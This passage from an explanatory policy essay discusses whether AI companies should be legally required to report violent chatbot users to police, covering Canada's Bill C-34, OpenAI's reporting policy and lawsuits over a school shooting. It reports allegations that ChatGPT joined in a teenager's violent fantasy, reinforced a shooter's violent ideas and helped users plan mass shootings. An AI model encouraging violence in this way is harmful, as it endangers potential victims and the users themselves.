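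Therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality, so they need a legal exception before they can warn anyone. Conversations with a chatbot generally have no such protection, and a company can give itself permission to disclose them in its terms of service.

In one respect, the comparison understates a company's responsibility. A therapist is expected to challenge a patient's violent fantasy, but ChatGPT reportedly joined in the Texas teenager's fantasy. A company whose product has encouraged someone's violent intentions has a stronger obligation to act than a bystander who overheard them.

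### Permission to report and a duty to report

According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the OpenAI privacy policy that covered Canadian users in June 2025 allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI therefore didn't need a new law to call the RCMP, but the policy left the decision to the company. A legal duty would remove that choice, at least in some cases, and penalize the company for getting it wrong.

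American law already requires online companies to tell a national clearing house about any apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is far more than the figure of about 200 police referrals in a quarter, mostly because the evidence is of a different kind. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images, whereas a violent conversation is evidence only of what might happen, and careful reviewers can disagree about it.

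A broad duty to report violent users could lead AI companies to over-report or to monitor less. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear obligations and heavy fines push companies towards caution. A company that faces a fine for missing an attacker, but no penalty for wrongly reporting an innocent person, will tend to report too many people. If companies are liable only for dangers they have noticed, they could also protect themselves by monitoring less. British Columbia has a case against OpenAI partly because OpenAI's own system flagged the account.

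A narrower duty to report would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only when a human reviewer has confirmed a credible threat of death or serious injury, leaving companies free to report less certain cases. It could also protect reports made in good faith and require reasonable monitoring. The rule still wouldn't have clearly required a referral in June 2025, because OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible planning, while the province says they found a credible risk. Whether a company had to report would depend largely on who has the authority to decide if a threat is credible.

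### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge and said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error". But as law firms describe it, the bill wouldn't require a chatbot company to call the police.

Bill C-34 would instead require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, the chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people and available at that moment. This might help someone in distress who is willing to talk. It would do little about a user who ignores the suggestion, and it might not apply to one who describes shootings without saying they intend to carry one out.

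The bill's transparency rules would require companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury, along with figures on how often they do so. The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by reporting that it has no criteria. Mondaq lists this requirement under social media, while the law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a similar obligation for every kind of regulated service, which would include chatbots. Published criteria would let outsiders compare companies, and the figures would be more useful if they came with outcomes.

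The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) also leaves gaps. It wouldn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content. Its definition of a chatbot service includes only systems that communicate over the internet and that the public can reach through a website or an app, so it wouldn't cover a model running on someone's own computer.

Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences. In November the bill was still before a Commons committee, and CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass* (2026) notes that it must then pass both the House and the Senate. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge again when he appeared before the committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes, and members could use them to require companies to report threats.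 Officials said in June that the bill might take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so enforcement would begin around the end of 2028.

### What the courts may decide first

Judges will probably reach the question sooner. British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September 2026, after 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting. They want the shooter's chat logs, changes to ChatGPT, and damages that include the cost of the emergency response and a new school. That month an American journalist published some of the conversations, and the Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

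The province argues that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police, and separately that it built an unsafe product, which reinforced the shooter's violent ideas. As part of the second claim, it criticises OpenAI's published guidelines for telling the model to "assume best intentions" about users. A court could accept either claim without the other. If it found only that the product was unsafe, companies would have reason to change how their chatbots respond, but they would learn little about when to contact the police. A ruling on the failure to warn could create something close to a *Tarasoff* duty for AI companies, at least in California, where several of the largest are based.

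To win on the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, the plaintiffs will have to show that it owed the victims a duty of care and that a referral would probably have changed the outcome. The chat logs are relevant to the duty of care because they show how clear the danger was, and police records are relevant to whether a referral would have helped. OpenAI could also argue that a California court shouldn't hear a case about events in Canada.

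Other American cases are mainly about what ChatGPT told people. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging among other things that the chatbot helps users plan mass shootings. If OpenAI is right that it found the Florida State account only after the attack, the Florida attorney general's criminal investigation also has no referral decision to examine.

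Senator Maggie Hassan's planned hearings on AI safety could reveal facts that lawsuits against one company won't. Senators could ask every large developer how many users it considered reporting, how many it reported, who made the decision and what the police found. OpenAI has committed only to including "relevant data" in its planned report on the second half of 2026.
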